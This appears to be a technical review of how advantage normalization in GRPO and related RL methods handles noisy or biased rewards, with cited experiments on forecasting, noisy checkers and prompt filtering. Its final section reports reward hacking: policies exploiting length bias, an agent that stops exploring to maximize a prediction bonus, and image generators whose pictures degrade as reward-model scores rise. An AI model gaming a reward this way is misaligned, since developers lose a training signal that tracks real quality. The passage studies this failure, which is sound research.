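The average lead of the 80% forecast is $0.7\times0.134-0.3\times0.405\approx-0.03$, so centring moves the policy towards the correct forecast of 70%. GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation when the event does not happen, so the loss of 0.405 counts no more than the gain of 0.134. The 80% forecast then gets the higher average advantage, because it scores better 70% of the time. For the same reason, GRPO gives 90% a higher average advantage than 80%, and 99% a higher one than 90%.

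For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec show that the expected advantage of a forecast is approximately

$$p\,\frac{r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}+(1-p)\,\frac{r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0},$$

where $p$ is the true probability, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the same quantities if it does not. Without the two divisors, the formula gives the true advantage. With them, the policy trains as if the two outcomes had probabilities proportional to $p/\sigma_1$ and $(1-p)/\sigma_0$.

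If the forecasts cluster closely around $\hat p$, then $\sigma_1$ is proportional to $1/\hat p$ and $\sigma_0$ to $1/(1-\hat p)$. The odds that the policy trains towards are therefore

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}.$$

A policy that already makes the correct forecast of 70% moves towards odds of $(7/3)^2$, or a probability of 84%. That move raises the target again, so the forecasts keep rising until they reach the highest value allowed.

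Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial data with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a yes answer. GRPO drove the forecasts to the minimum of 1% or the maximum of 99%. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the forecast probability and how often the event occurred.

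| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

All four methods had nearly the same accuracy, which here measures only whether a forecast is on the correct side of 50%. On the artificial data, varying the strength of PPO-style clipping made almost no difference, so clipping is not the cause. The GRPO figure for the gene experiments comes from late in training, after its validation reward had begun to fall. Stopping earlier would probably have limited the damage.

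*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. The model was trained to search the news and forecast events from a prediction market, some with more than two possible outcomes. Its forecasts were measured by Brier score (the squared error of the stated probabilities, where lower is better). Before training, the model scored 0.731. After 39 training steps, it scored 0.673 without the division and 0.763 with it, so training with GRPO made its forecasts worse.

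Part of that gap comes from invalid outputs, of which GRPO produced 121 in 3,188 forecasts and centring only 3. But Ye and colleagues found that the gap was still significant among forecasts that were valid in both runs. A second pair of runs, with a logarithmic reward and very few invalid outputs, gave a similar difference (0.687 against 0.779). Accuracy did not differ significantly in either pair. The division exaggerated the probabilities in these runs, but Ye and colleagues prove that with more than two outcomes it can instead flatten them or shift them between outcomes.

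This bias is in the expected update, so a larger batch would not fix it. It could arise if a different judge, chosen at random, scored each group. Judges who used a narrow range of scores would then have as much influence as those who used a wide range, whereas centring alone would give them less. The bias does not arise directly with a fixed reward model, which always gives the same answer the same score.

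### When averaging is enough

Independent errors are less dangerous, because they cancel on average. If an error is unrelated to the content of the answer, it raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others without favouring any kind. Let $F(x)$ be the policy's average true quality on prompt $x$. With the division and a large group, the expected update is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta F(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}}=\sqrt{R}\;\frac{\nabla_\theta F(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f)}}.$$

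The update still points towards higher true quality, but the errors enlarge the divisor, so the update is $\sqrt R$ times its size under error-free GRPO. In the earlier example, the update is 45% of its error-free size for the narrow prompt and more than 99% for the wide prompt, so GRPO partly discounts unreliable prompts.

The rest is random variation around the expected update, and sampling more answers reduces it. The lower bound on this variation in *RAGEN-2* is also inversely proportional to the number of answers. If the errors are unrelated to the size of the log-probability gradients, the number of answers needed for a given relative precision on one prompt is proportional to $1/R$. The narrow prompt then needs five times as many answers as it would with perfect scores, with or without the division.

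How much the division harms a whole batch depends on whether its narrow prompts carry any signal. Suppose the gradients of all prompts with a signal point in the same direction and have the same size once quality differences are on a common scale. For the two prompts in the example, GRPO then needs only about 4% more answers than centring to estimate the common direction equally well. The 40% error share overstates the harm because the division also amplifies the narrow prompt's useful signal. If the narrow prompt had no true quality differences, GRPO would need about twice as many answers as centring. With nine such prompts for every wide one, it would need about nine times as many.

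Averaging reduces a learned reward model's error only across different answers, because the model repeats its error whenever the policy repeats an answer. If answers with a common feature, such as length, all receive errors in the same direction, more samples only make the estimate of the wrong policy update more precise.

Wrong verdicts from a checker are a special case. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, assume that a checker accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of incorrect answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of correct ones, at random. They prove that with centring, the expected update keeps its direction and shrinks by a factor of $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With the division, the factor is

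$$(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the observed ones. As with Hou's noisy checker, the errors usually enlarge the divisor, so GRPO loses more of the update than centring does, especially on questions that the policy almost never or almost always solves.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* describes group methods as damping the noise in individual scores, though its theory shows that this damping has limits. With noisy rewards and a KL penalty of fixed strength, GRPO still improves on the starting policy but settles at a lower success rate than it would with perfect rewards. Longer training does not close the gap, because the errors weaken the reward term and leave the penalty unchanged.

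The experiments give some evidence that the division is harmless with this kind of noise. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, using either error-free rewards or two learned reward models whose scores they converted to 0 or 1. The table gives final accuracy without any noise correction.

| Source of the rewards | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 74.33% | 78.38% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 72.61% | 76.47% |
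| AceMath-7B-RM | 70.90% | 72.37% |

GRPO was ahead in all three cases, even though the first reward model accepted about 22% of incorrect answers and rejected 32% of correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2% of incorrect answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. Dr. GRPO also omits the division by answer length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Converting the scores to 0 and 1 removes the near-ties, where dividing by the standard deviation would do the most harm.

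El Mansouri and colleagues then tried to undo the noise. They estimated the two error rates from labelled examples and replaced each observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-},$$

which equals the true reward on average. With Dr. GRPO, this raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 points across two policies and the two reward models. On programming problems, with a third reward model, it added 0.1 and 1.5 points.

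These gains probably do not come from removing noise. The experiments used the same two error rates for every prompt, so after centring, the correction only multiplies all advantages by one constant, 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM and 2.2 for the other reward model used on GSM8K. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty but cannot change which answers or prompts the update favours. In one test with artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with the correction and 65.7% with error-free rewards, which is easier to explain by a stronger reward term than by less noise.

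With GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction completely. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replaced the divisor with an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, and accuracy rose by 2.7 and 2.8 points with the two reward models. They also ran GRPO with corrected rewards and the usual divisor, which should have performed the same as GRPO without correction. Accuracy was 3.7 points lower with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other, so differences of about three points could be due to chance.

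A more direct remedy is to make the scores more accurate. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) benchmarks language models that judge whether sources support a text's claims. It treats disagreement between judges as a sign of noisy rewards and recommends combining several judges. If their errors are independent, averaging the scores of four judges divides $\tau^2$ by four, which would raise the narrow prompt's reliability from 0.2 to 0.5. Averaging would not remove errors that the judges share.

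## The case for filtering prompts or scaling by batch instead

Some researchers conclude that a group with little reward variance should count less than one with more. They skip it, give it little weight, or replace its answers with more informative ones.

### Penalties that outweigh the reward

*RAGEN-2*, an April 2026 paper on training agents that act over several turns, makes a detailed case for skipping prompts whose answers all score the same. Besides the rewards, its training loss contains a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output. Neither depends on the scores, so both keep changing the policy even on those prompts.

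The team sorted prompts into six equal-sized buckets by reward variance and measured the gradient from each part of the loss. The gradient from the rewards grew steadily from the lowest-variance bucket to the highest, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms was about the same in all six. The paper describes the lowest bucket inconsistently. According to the main text, the reward gradient there nearly vanishes, but according to the figure's caption, it is still substantial and carries almost no useful signal.

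The first description leads to an argument about dominance. Let $g_{\mathrm{reg}}$ be the gradient of the KL and entropy terms. By the Cauchy-Schwarz bound on the reward gradient, these terms' share of the two gradients' combined size is at least

$$\frac{\|g_{\mathrm{reg}}\|}{\|g_{\mathrm{reg}}\|+\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}}.$$

If $\|g_{\mathrm{reg}}\|$ is 0.1 and the last square root is 1, the share is at least 9% when the reward variance is 1 and at least 91% when it is 0.0001. The team blames this imbalance for what they call template collapse, in which the policy's reasoning still varies from sample to sample but hardly depends on the problem.

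This argument assumes that advantages are centred but not divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which enlarges the reward gradient on low-variance prompts without changing the KL and entropy terms, so those terms need not dominate the update.

### Noise under group normalization

For GRPO, the paper has a separate proposition that fits the caption better. Suppose each score contains random noise of variance $\tau^2$. The squared error of a prompt's gradient estimate from $G$ answers then satisfies

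$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g-g\|^2\;\ge\;\frac1G\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}[r]}\;\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2.$$

If the noise stays the same, halving the reward variance doubles this bound. But $\mathrm{Var}[r]$ includes the noise, so it cannot fall below $\tau^2$, and the ratio $\tau^2/\mathrm{Var}[r]$ is one minus the reliability. For the narrow and wide prompts of the previous section, this ratio is 0.80 and 0.01 respectively. The proposition therefore supports skipping unreliable prompts, but low-variance prompts only where low variance indicates unreliability.

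*RAGEN-2* treats reward variance as a proxy for signal but acknowledges that high variance can also come from noise. It tests this in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice and sometimes slips in an unintended direction. Filtering by variance had a clear advantage when up to half of the moves were random, but the advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. A reward model that scores some prompts erratically could undermine the filter in the same way.

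### The top-p filter

At each training step, the filter works as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers for every prompt and compute the variance of each group's scores.
2. Rank the prompts from highest variance to lowest.
3. Add up the variances from the top until the running total reaches a share $\rho$ of the batch's total variance.
4. Update the policy on the prompts counted so far and ignore the rest.

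Suppose eight prompts have reward variances of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 10. With $\rho=0.9$, the usual setting in the experiments, the filter keeps the first three. Training still samples answers for all eight prompts, but the update takes less compute. In three comparisons on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the filter cut the time per step by 26% to 41%.

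The filter's effect depends on how the advantage is computed. With centring alone, the five dropped prompts would supply only 10% of the total squared advantage, so the filter mostly removes their KL and entropy terms. With GRPO, each of the four dropped prompts whose scores differ would count as much as a kept prompt. If those four carry only noise, dropping them reduces the noise variance of the summed reward gradient by more than half without losing any signal.

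### Results across tasks and algorithms

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B on several tasks with four algorithms, including DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that already drops groups with identical scores. The table shows the peak success rate in percent without the filter, and the change due to the filter in parentheses. MetaMathQA and Countdown are mathematics tasks.

| Task | PPO | DAPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
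|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9 (+16.0) | 16.2 (+5.1) | 12.1 (+9.0) | 12.1 (−0.4) |
| FrozenLake | 67.0 (+10.9) | 66.8 (+2.1) | 70.9 (−3.0) | 23.2 (+0.6) |
| MetaMathQA | 92.6 (+0.6) | 90.8 (+2.8) | 91.2 (+1.2) | 91.2 (+1.4) |
| Countdown | 97.9 (0.0) | 95.7 (+1.6) | 95.7 (+2.2) | 96.5 (+1.4) |
| Average change | +6.9 | +2.9 | +2.4 | +0.8 |

The paper gives GRPO's average change as 3.7, which does not match its four results. The filter helped GRPO more than Dr. GRPO, as one would expect if the filter removes noise that GRPO amplifies when it divides by a group's standard deviation. But the filter helped PPO most, and PPO does not do this division, so amplified noise cannot be the whole explanation. Each success rate comes from 512 validation problems, so changes of two or three points could be due to chance. With PPO, the filter also raised the average for every other model the team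 tried, including Llama3.2-3B by 5.3 points.

A more direct test on Sokoban used only a quarter of the prompts at each step. Training on the quarter with the highest variance reached a success rate of 21.1%, while the other quarters, in descending order of variance, reached 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. Sokoban's rewards may explain these results. Solving the puzzle earns 10 points, placing a box earns 1, and each action subtracts 0.1. In a group with almost no variance, the attempts probably differ only in the number of actions. GRPO would give those differences as much weight as the difference between success and failure, even though they provide little information about how to solve the puzzle.

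In another Sokoban comparison, keeping the half of the prompts with the highest variance gave 44%, against 17% without a filter, but keeping the half with the lowest variance still gave 29%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from something other than choosing informative prompts. Results also vary a good deal between runs, as two unfiltered runs with the same number of prompts and answers reached 12.9% and 15.6%.

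### Batch normalization as a middle course

Batch normalization weakens low-variance prompts gradually instead of dropping them. Li, Jiang and colleagues show that a group's squared advantages then add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(A_i^{\mathrm{batch}}\big)^2=(G-1)\,\frac{s^2}{(s_{\mathrm{batch}}+\varepsilon)^2},$$

so each group's share of the total is its share of the reward variance. Prompt A from the first worked example gets about 0.01% of the total and prompt B the rest, exactly as with centring. The shared divisor only keeps the overall size of the updates steady. If scores become more similar everywhere late in training, $s_{\mathrm{batch}}$ falls and the advantages keep their typical size, whereas with centring alone they would shrink.

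Hu and colleagues prefer scaling by batch to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation for three reasons. The first is that the random divisor introduces bias. The second is that nearly equal scores make the advantage "explode", but this is overstated, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.47 however close the scores are. The third is that GRPO rewards an answer for beating other answers to the same prompt, not for scoring well overall, which they think encourages overfitting. That objection applies equally to subtracting the group's mean, which one version of their method also does.

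Their experiments compare GRPO with versions of REINFORCE++, their batch-normalized algorithm.

| Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-Arena-Hard, after training with a learned reward model | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Logic puzzles, average | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics contest | 18.96 | 21.04 |
| AMC 2023 mathematics contest | 59.22 | 60.47 |
| MATH-500 | 73.00 | 72.00 |
| Mathematics with Python tools, average | 22.58 | 24.10 |

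Only the first row uses a learned reward model, which the team trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. REINFORCE++ matched GRPO there with one answer per prompt instead of four, and its KL divergence from the starting policy grew more slowly. But with a single answer, REINFORCE++ must also use the batch mean as its baseline, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the divisor. RLOO, which has no divisor, scored only 44.6 with four answers. In the experiment with Python tools, the two methods also used different estimates of the KL penalty.

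In another experiment, the team trained on 30 problems from AIME 2024. GRPO scored 95.0% on them and 0.0% on AIME 2025, while REINFORCE++ scored 71.0% and 2.5%. The difference on the training problems is large, but the difference on AIME 2025 is less than one problem out of 30.

Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a much larger study that found batch normalization slightly better than group normalization. Ge and colleagues found group normalization better in their smaller runs on mathematics. With binary rewards, the choice of divisor seems to make little difference, and which one does better seems to depend on the setup.

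### Noise from a known source

The recommendation study by Li, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) is especially useful because they knew the source of the noise and could remove it in steps. In their main dataset, Reddit users ask for films, and an average of 5.3 others reply with suggestions. The model answers each request with a ranked list of 20 titles.

The existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one of the people who replied. Each position in the list earns 1 if that person named the title at that position and 0 otherwise. Rank-GRPO samples eight lists per request and computes a separate group-normalized advantage at each position. Most titles come from only one person, so the choice of person accounts for 85% of the variance of the advantages.

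Two other rewards remove this randomness. The mean reward is the share of respondents who named a title, and the union reward is 1 if anyone named it. The mean reward creates the problem that supporters of batch normalization worry about. Suppose only one of the eight lists has a matching title at some position, and only one of 40 people suggested that title. As noted earlier, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the list's reward of 0.025 the same advantage, 2.47, as a reward of 1. With a batch divisor of 0.088, which the team measured before reinforcement learning when sampling requests equally, the advantage would be 0.25 if one person suggested the title and 9.9 if all 40 did.

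The next table gives Qwen3.5-2B's test results as the percentage of each person's suggestions that the model's list contains. Sampling by reply makes a request with ten replies appear ten times as often as a request with one.

| Reward | Requests sampled | Group divisor | Batch divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | by reply | 20.97 | 20.43 |
| One person | equally | 21.13 | 20.93 |
| Mean | equally | 22.53 | 21.95 |
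| Union | equally | 22.53 | 21.84 |

Even with the mean reward, group normalization was ahead in every row. With the union reward, its lead disappeared in the 4B and 9B models.

A second experiment had a different result. The team sampled requests by reply and averaged the reward over one, two, four or all respondents. Averaging over more respondents removes more of the noise. These are average validation results on the same measure.

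| Divisor | One person | Two | Four | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed value for all runs | 23.52 | 24.00 | 24.67 | 24.86 |
| Group | 24.00 | 24.26 | 24.65 | 23.68 |

With a fixed divisor, results improved as the noise fell, and batch normalization showed a similar trend. With group normalization, results improved as rewards were averaged over up to four people, then fell below the starting point. Li, Jiang and colleagues think this is because averaging over everyone creates tiny differences in reward, which the group divisor enlarges. Sampling by reply also most often draws the requests with the most respondents, which have the smallest differences. When the team sampled requests equally, the same reward did well with group normalization.

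The harm seems to require very small differences in reward on a large share of the training prompts. A learned reward model can produce such differences on any prompt, so the second experiment is probably the better guide to the risks of using one.

### Groups with exactly equal scores

Changing the divisor doesn't help when all the scores in a group are identical. DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling, which generates more groups than needed and trains only on those whose scores differ.

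Li, Jiang and colleagues tried this filtering, called dynamic sampling, with Rank-GRPO by generating answers to three times as many requests as they used. Scores differed at one or more positions in 45% of the generated groups, compared with 99% of the groups they kept. Test results rose only from 20.97 to 21.19, a difference that could be chance, and each step took nearly three times as long. A union reward, which counts everyone's suggestions instead of one person's, worked much better and finished 1.34 points above dynamic sampling. Before training, it reduced the share of comparisons in which all eight lists got the same reward from 55.0% to 12.4%.

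Another option is to put different answers into the group. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained models on about 4,300 mathematics problems that the base model had solved in all eight attempts. In each all-correct group, they replaced two of the eight answers with wrong solutions, produced by asking the policy to solve the problem incorrectly. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks for this method and some of the alternatives.

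| Change to all-correct groups | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Wrong solutions written by the policy | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Correct reasoning with a wrong final answer | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| Two scores of zero with no answers attached | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| A learned reward model's score added to the reward | 29.62 | 40.24 |

The two artificial zeros lower the group's mean, so each of the eight correct answers gets the same advantage of 0.47. This nonzero advantage is not enough, because the update raises the probability of whatever the policy wrote without distinguishing better answers from worse ones. With eight artificial zeros, the advantage doubles to 0.97 and the larger model's average falls to 32.36. Wrong solutions written by the policy, unlike artificial zeros, give the update specific outputs to make less likely.

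The last row concerns learned reward models. In an all-correct group, the checker gives every answer the same reward, so that reward cancels and leaves only the reward model's score times a fixed weight. GRPO's division cancels the weight too, so even tiny differences in the reward model's scores affect training as much as large ones would. Both models improved, which suggests that those differences contained some information. Yang and colleagues did not run the same test without the division.

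### Choosing prompts before sampling

Filtering wastes the answers it discards. *MMR1*, the paper on reasoning about images and text, avoids some of this waste by choosing prompts that are likely to have high reward variance. Its method, variance-aware sampling, gives each prompt the score

$$\alpha\,p(1-p)+\beta\,D,$$

where $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that a checker accepts, $D$ measures how much the answers differ in wording or reasoning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. Part of each batch consists of prompts drawn in proportion to this score, and the rest is a uniform random sample that keeps every prompt in play. The method regularly samples new answers to all the prompts to update their scores, which adds to the cost.

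If $\beta$ is zero and the whole batch uses these scores, the method samples a question in proportion to its reward variance, $p(1-p)$. With GRPO and large groups, the weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ is then proportional to

$$p(1-p)\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Under variance-aware sampling, a question with a 5% success rate gets 44% of the weight of one with a 50% success rate. It would get equal weight under centring and 2.3 times as much under ordinary GRPO. Variance-aware sampling more than cancels the extra weight GRPO gives to very easy and very hard questions. Ge and colleagues' variant, which samples in proportion to the standard deviation, cancels it exactly.

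The supporting theorem in *MMR1* assumes that a prompt's squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of its reward variance. That assumption fails if the variance is mostly noise, so the theorem does not justify favoring high-variance prompts when the reward model is unreliable.

### Small differences that are real

The main objection to all of these methods is that low variance does not show whether the model being trained can learn anything from a prompt. The next table adds a third prompt, the compressed one, to the narrow and wide ones. On it, the reward model shrinks both the true differences and its errors to a tenth of their size on the wide prompt. The last three columns give each prompt's share of the total squared advantage.

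| Prompt | Reward variance | Reliability | Batch normalization | Group normalization | Top-p filter, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1.01 | 0.99 | 97.8% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Narrow | 0.0125 | 0.20 | 1.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Compressed | 0.0101 | 0.99 | 1.0% | 33.3% | 0% |

The compressed prompt is as reliable as the wide one, but batch normalization and the filter both treat it like the unreliable narrow prompt. The reward model that Razin and colleagues constructed is an extreme case. At almost every step, a top-p filter would drop the half of the prompts whose scores were shrunk, so the policy would learn only from the other half, much as it did with RLOO.

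A filter could also drop a whole subject. If a reward model's scores have a variance of 0.02 on each poetry prompt and 1 on each programming prompt, the variances in a batch with four prompts of each kind add up to 4.08. The programming prompts supply 98% of that total, so a filter with $\rho=0.9$ drops all the poetry prompts. With a checker's binary rewards, a dropped question can return once the policy begins to solve it or to fail at it. But if a reward model always compresses its scores for poems, the filter would exclude them throughout training.

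Some evidence suggests that filtering out prompts can hurt training. *RAGEN-2* notes that the filtered update is generally biased relative to the average over all prompts (Appendix J) and warns that aggressive filtering may narrow exploration. In one FrozenLake run with GRPO, where the prompts had similar reward variances, the filter lowered success by 5.0 points. *RAGEN-2* suggests dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' reward variances by their mean before using the filter. This ratio was 0.33 in that run and above 1.1 in two Sokoban runs where the filter helped, though three runs are too few to set a threshold.

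A filter would throw away the saturated problems that Yang and colleagues used, but these problems proved useful once their groups contained wrong solutions. When such problems made up only 40% of the training data, adding wrong solutions still raised the average score from 37.97 to 39.78.

The recommendation study is a rough analogy for neglected subjects. When training sampled by reply, it reached only a quarter of the single-respondent requests in 2,000 steps. Sampling all requests equally, with the same reward and the group divisor, raised the test result from 20.94 to 22.13 when every request had equal weight. The result barely changed when requests with more replies had more weight, so an average dominated by well-trained prompts can hide worse results on the others.

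Sampling a share of each batch uniformly, as in *MMR1*, limits this risk. Ranking prompts only against others on the same subject would also limit it. Training the reward model on the policy's own answers can instead widen the score gaps before any filter is applied.

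## Small reward differences that a policy learns to exploit

Averaging does not remove a consistent error in a reward model's scores. If the model scores every long answer slightly too high, for example, the policy can exploit the error by writing longer answers. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can enlarge small score differences, which is much riskier when they come from this kind of error.

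### Random error and consistent bias

In the earlier example, true quality had a standard deviation of 0.05 on the narrow prompt and 1.0 on the wide prompt, and the error had a standard deviation of 0.1 on both. Suppose that the error now comes entirely from length. Half of the policy's answers are long, and the reward model scores long answers 0.1 too high and short answers 0.1 too low. If length is unrelated to quality, the reliability is still 0.20 on the narrow prompt and 0.99 on the wide prompt.

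With centred advantages, long answers get an advantage 0.2 higher on average than short ones on both prompts. Under GRPO with large groups, this gap is 1.79 on the narrow prompt and 0.20 on the wide one. On the wide prompt, both methods give an answer an advantage of about 1 for quality one standard deviation above average. Relative to that quality advantage, the length gap added across both prompts is five times as large under GRPO.

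A bias toward longer responses that is present on every prompt also accumulates: over 10,000 prompts, its effect is 10,000 times its effect on one prompt, while the net effect of random errors is only about 100 times as large because they partly cancel.

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, describe this kind of bias for a policy that proposes improvements to software. They write an idea's score as its quality plus a fixed offset for its family of methods. When they trained with GRPO, the policy concentrated on a few families, and more accurate scoring made this worse. As the scoring model's accuracy at ranking pairs rose from 55% to 67% and then 83%, the largest family's share of the ideas rose from 49.1% to 58.8% and then 62.5%. Better scoring removes random error but can leave consistent differences between families. Some of those differences may reflect real differences in quality,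 since a family's average score combines its average quality with its offset.

Their remedy subtracts a correction proportional to the group's standard deviation $s$ from the scores of favoured families. According to their theorem, which ignores the correction's own effect on $s$, this removes a fraction $\beta s/\sigma_\mu$ of the difference between families, where $\beta$ sets the correction's strength and $\sigma_\mu$ is the standard deviation of the families' average scores. The correction is therefore weakest in low-variance groups, where a bias can most easily decide the ranking.

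### A small bonus that took over training

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent has up to 50 steps and gets a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step it also predicts simple features of its next observation, such as its location and whether it will see any objects, and a program scores the prediction from 0 to 1. The agent gets a bonus of $\lambda(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})$, where $\Phi_t$ is the score at step $t$. Over a whole attempt the bonuses add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T-\Phi_0)$, which is at most $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, this maximum is a hundredth of the reward for success.

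When all four attempts in a group fail, the task reward is the same for each of them. The only remaining differences come from the bonus and from a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. If attempt $i$ has a total prediction gain of $u_i$ and total penalties of $p_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda(u_i-\bar u)-(p_i-\bar p)}{\sigma_{\lambda u-p}+\varepsilon}\;\approx\;\frac{u_i-\bar u}{\sigma_u},$$

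where the approximation holds if the bonus varies much more than the penalties and $\varepsilon$. The coefficient $\lambda$ cancels, so making the bonus smaller does not make it less influential until the penalties or $\varepsilon$ become comparable. Wang tested this with Qwen3-4B. Success rates in the next table are averages over the last six checks during training.

| Bonus coefficient | Advantages in all-fail groups reached | Final success rate |
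|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

Without the bonus, the success rate was 49.5%. A tenfold change in the coefficient made no visible difference to the advantages, and training collapsed in all three runs. The title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprises does not stay in a dark room, which is roughly what the collapsed agents did. In replays of a smaller model, the collapsed policy visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous action. The collapsed policy's predictions were perfect, and it almost never made an invalid move.

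The collapse reinforces itself because an agent that stays in familiar places solves fewer tasks, which produces more groups without a success, and in those groups the bonus drives the update. In the two runs with this measurement, the share of groups without a success rose to 100%. When Wang removed the division 70 steps after another run had collapsed, the agent did not recover, because it had no successful attempts to reinforce.

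Removing the division from the start prevented the collapse. The last column of this table gives results from a separate evaluation on 140 games.

| Training | Success late in training | Success on 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no bonus | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| GRPO with the bonus | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Bonus, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No bonus, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Bonus, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
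| Random bonus with the same variance | 23.4% | – |

Without the division, the bonus neither helped nor hurt. RLOO and batch normalization also avoided the collapse, which suggests that the division within each group caused it. Normalizing the bonus separately, as GDPO does, and capping its contribution prevented the collapse but left success on the 140 games at 27.9% and 32.1% in two runs, below ordinary GRPO. Separate normalization helped in the earlier tool-calling experiment, where it strengthened a small reward that the developers wanted the model to learn, but the small reward it strengthened in ALFWorld was not worth learning.

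The last row of the table compares random error with an exploitable signal. Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that had the same variance at each step and that the policy could not influence. In a single run, this lowered success by 26 points, but the policy never collapsed completely. Two other bonuses that the policy could influence, one for improving its predictions and one for recalling facts, did not cause a collapse either, so exploitability alone is not enough to cause one.

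This case is more extreme than training on a reward model in several ways. Wang's software pools every step of the four attempts, up to 200 values, to compute the mean and standard deviation. An advantage can then reach about 14, whereas in a group of four complete answers it cannot exceed 1.5. When no attempt in a group succeeds, the task reward contains no information, while a reward model's scores may still reflect some real differences in quality. A program computed the prediction bonus accurately, so the problem was what the bonus rewarded, not measurement error.

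Wang, the sole author, tested one family of models with a quarter of the usual training budget and ran most variants only once. But the collapse recurred with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, with groups of 8 and 16, and in WebShop, a shopping simulation. In WebShop, the success rate was 60.4% without the bonus, 1.0% with it, and 59.4% with the bonus but no division.

### Near-equal images and pairwise win rates

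*Pref-GRPO* reports this kind of exploitation with learned reward models. It trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. With a reward model called UnifiedReward, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, another reward model, colours became oversaturated and image quality collapsed at around step 160. The paper attributes these failures to an "illusory advantage" that arises when GRPO magnifies the small differences between nearly equal scores. HPSv2's scores varied less within groups and its images deteriorated sooner, as this explanation predicts, but other differences between the two reward models could also be responsible.

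The proposed remedy replaces scores with win rates. A judge model compares every pair of images in the group, and the reward for image $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf 1[\,i\text{ beats }j\,].$$

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean win rate and divides by the standard deviation as usual. The team also computed win rates from UnifiedReward's scores to separate the effect of using win rates from the effect of the new judge. UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images match their prompts, and PickScore measures image quality.

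| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 |
| Pairwise judge, 10% of verdicts reversed at random | 67.92 | 70.12 | 22.90 |

Of the 5.84-point gain on UniGenBench over UnifiedReward's scores, 0.70 came from converting those scores to win rates and 5.14 from changing the judge. The team nevertheless considers win rates the key to stability, because the images darkened much less with them, even without the new judge. The darkening does not appear as a loss in the table's three measures, all of which improved with training on UnifiedReward's scores.

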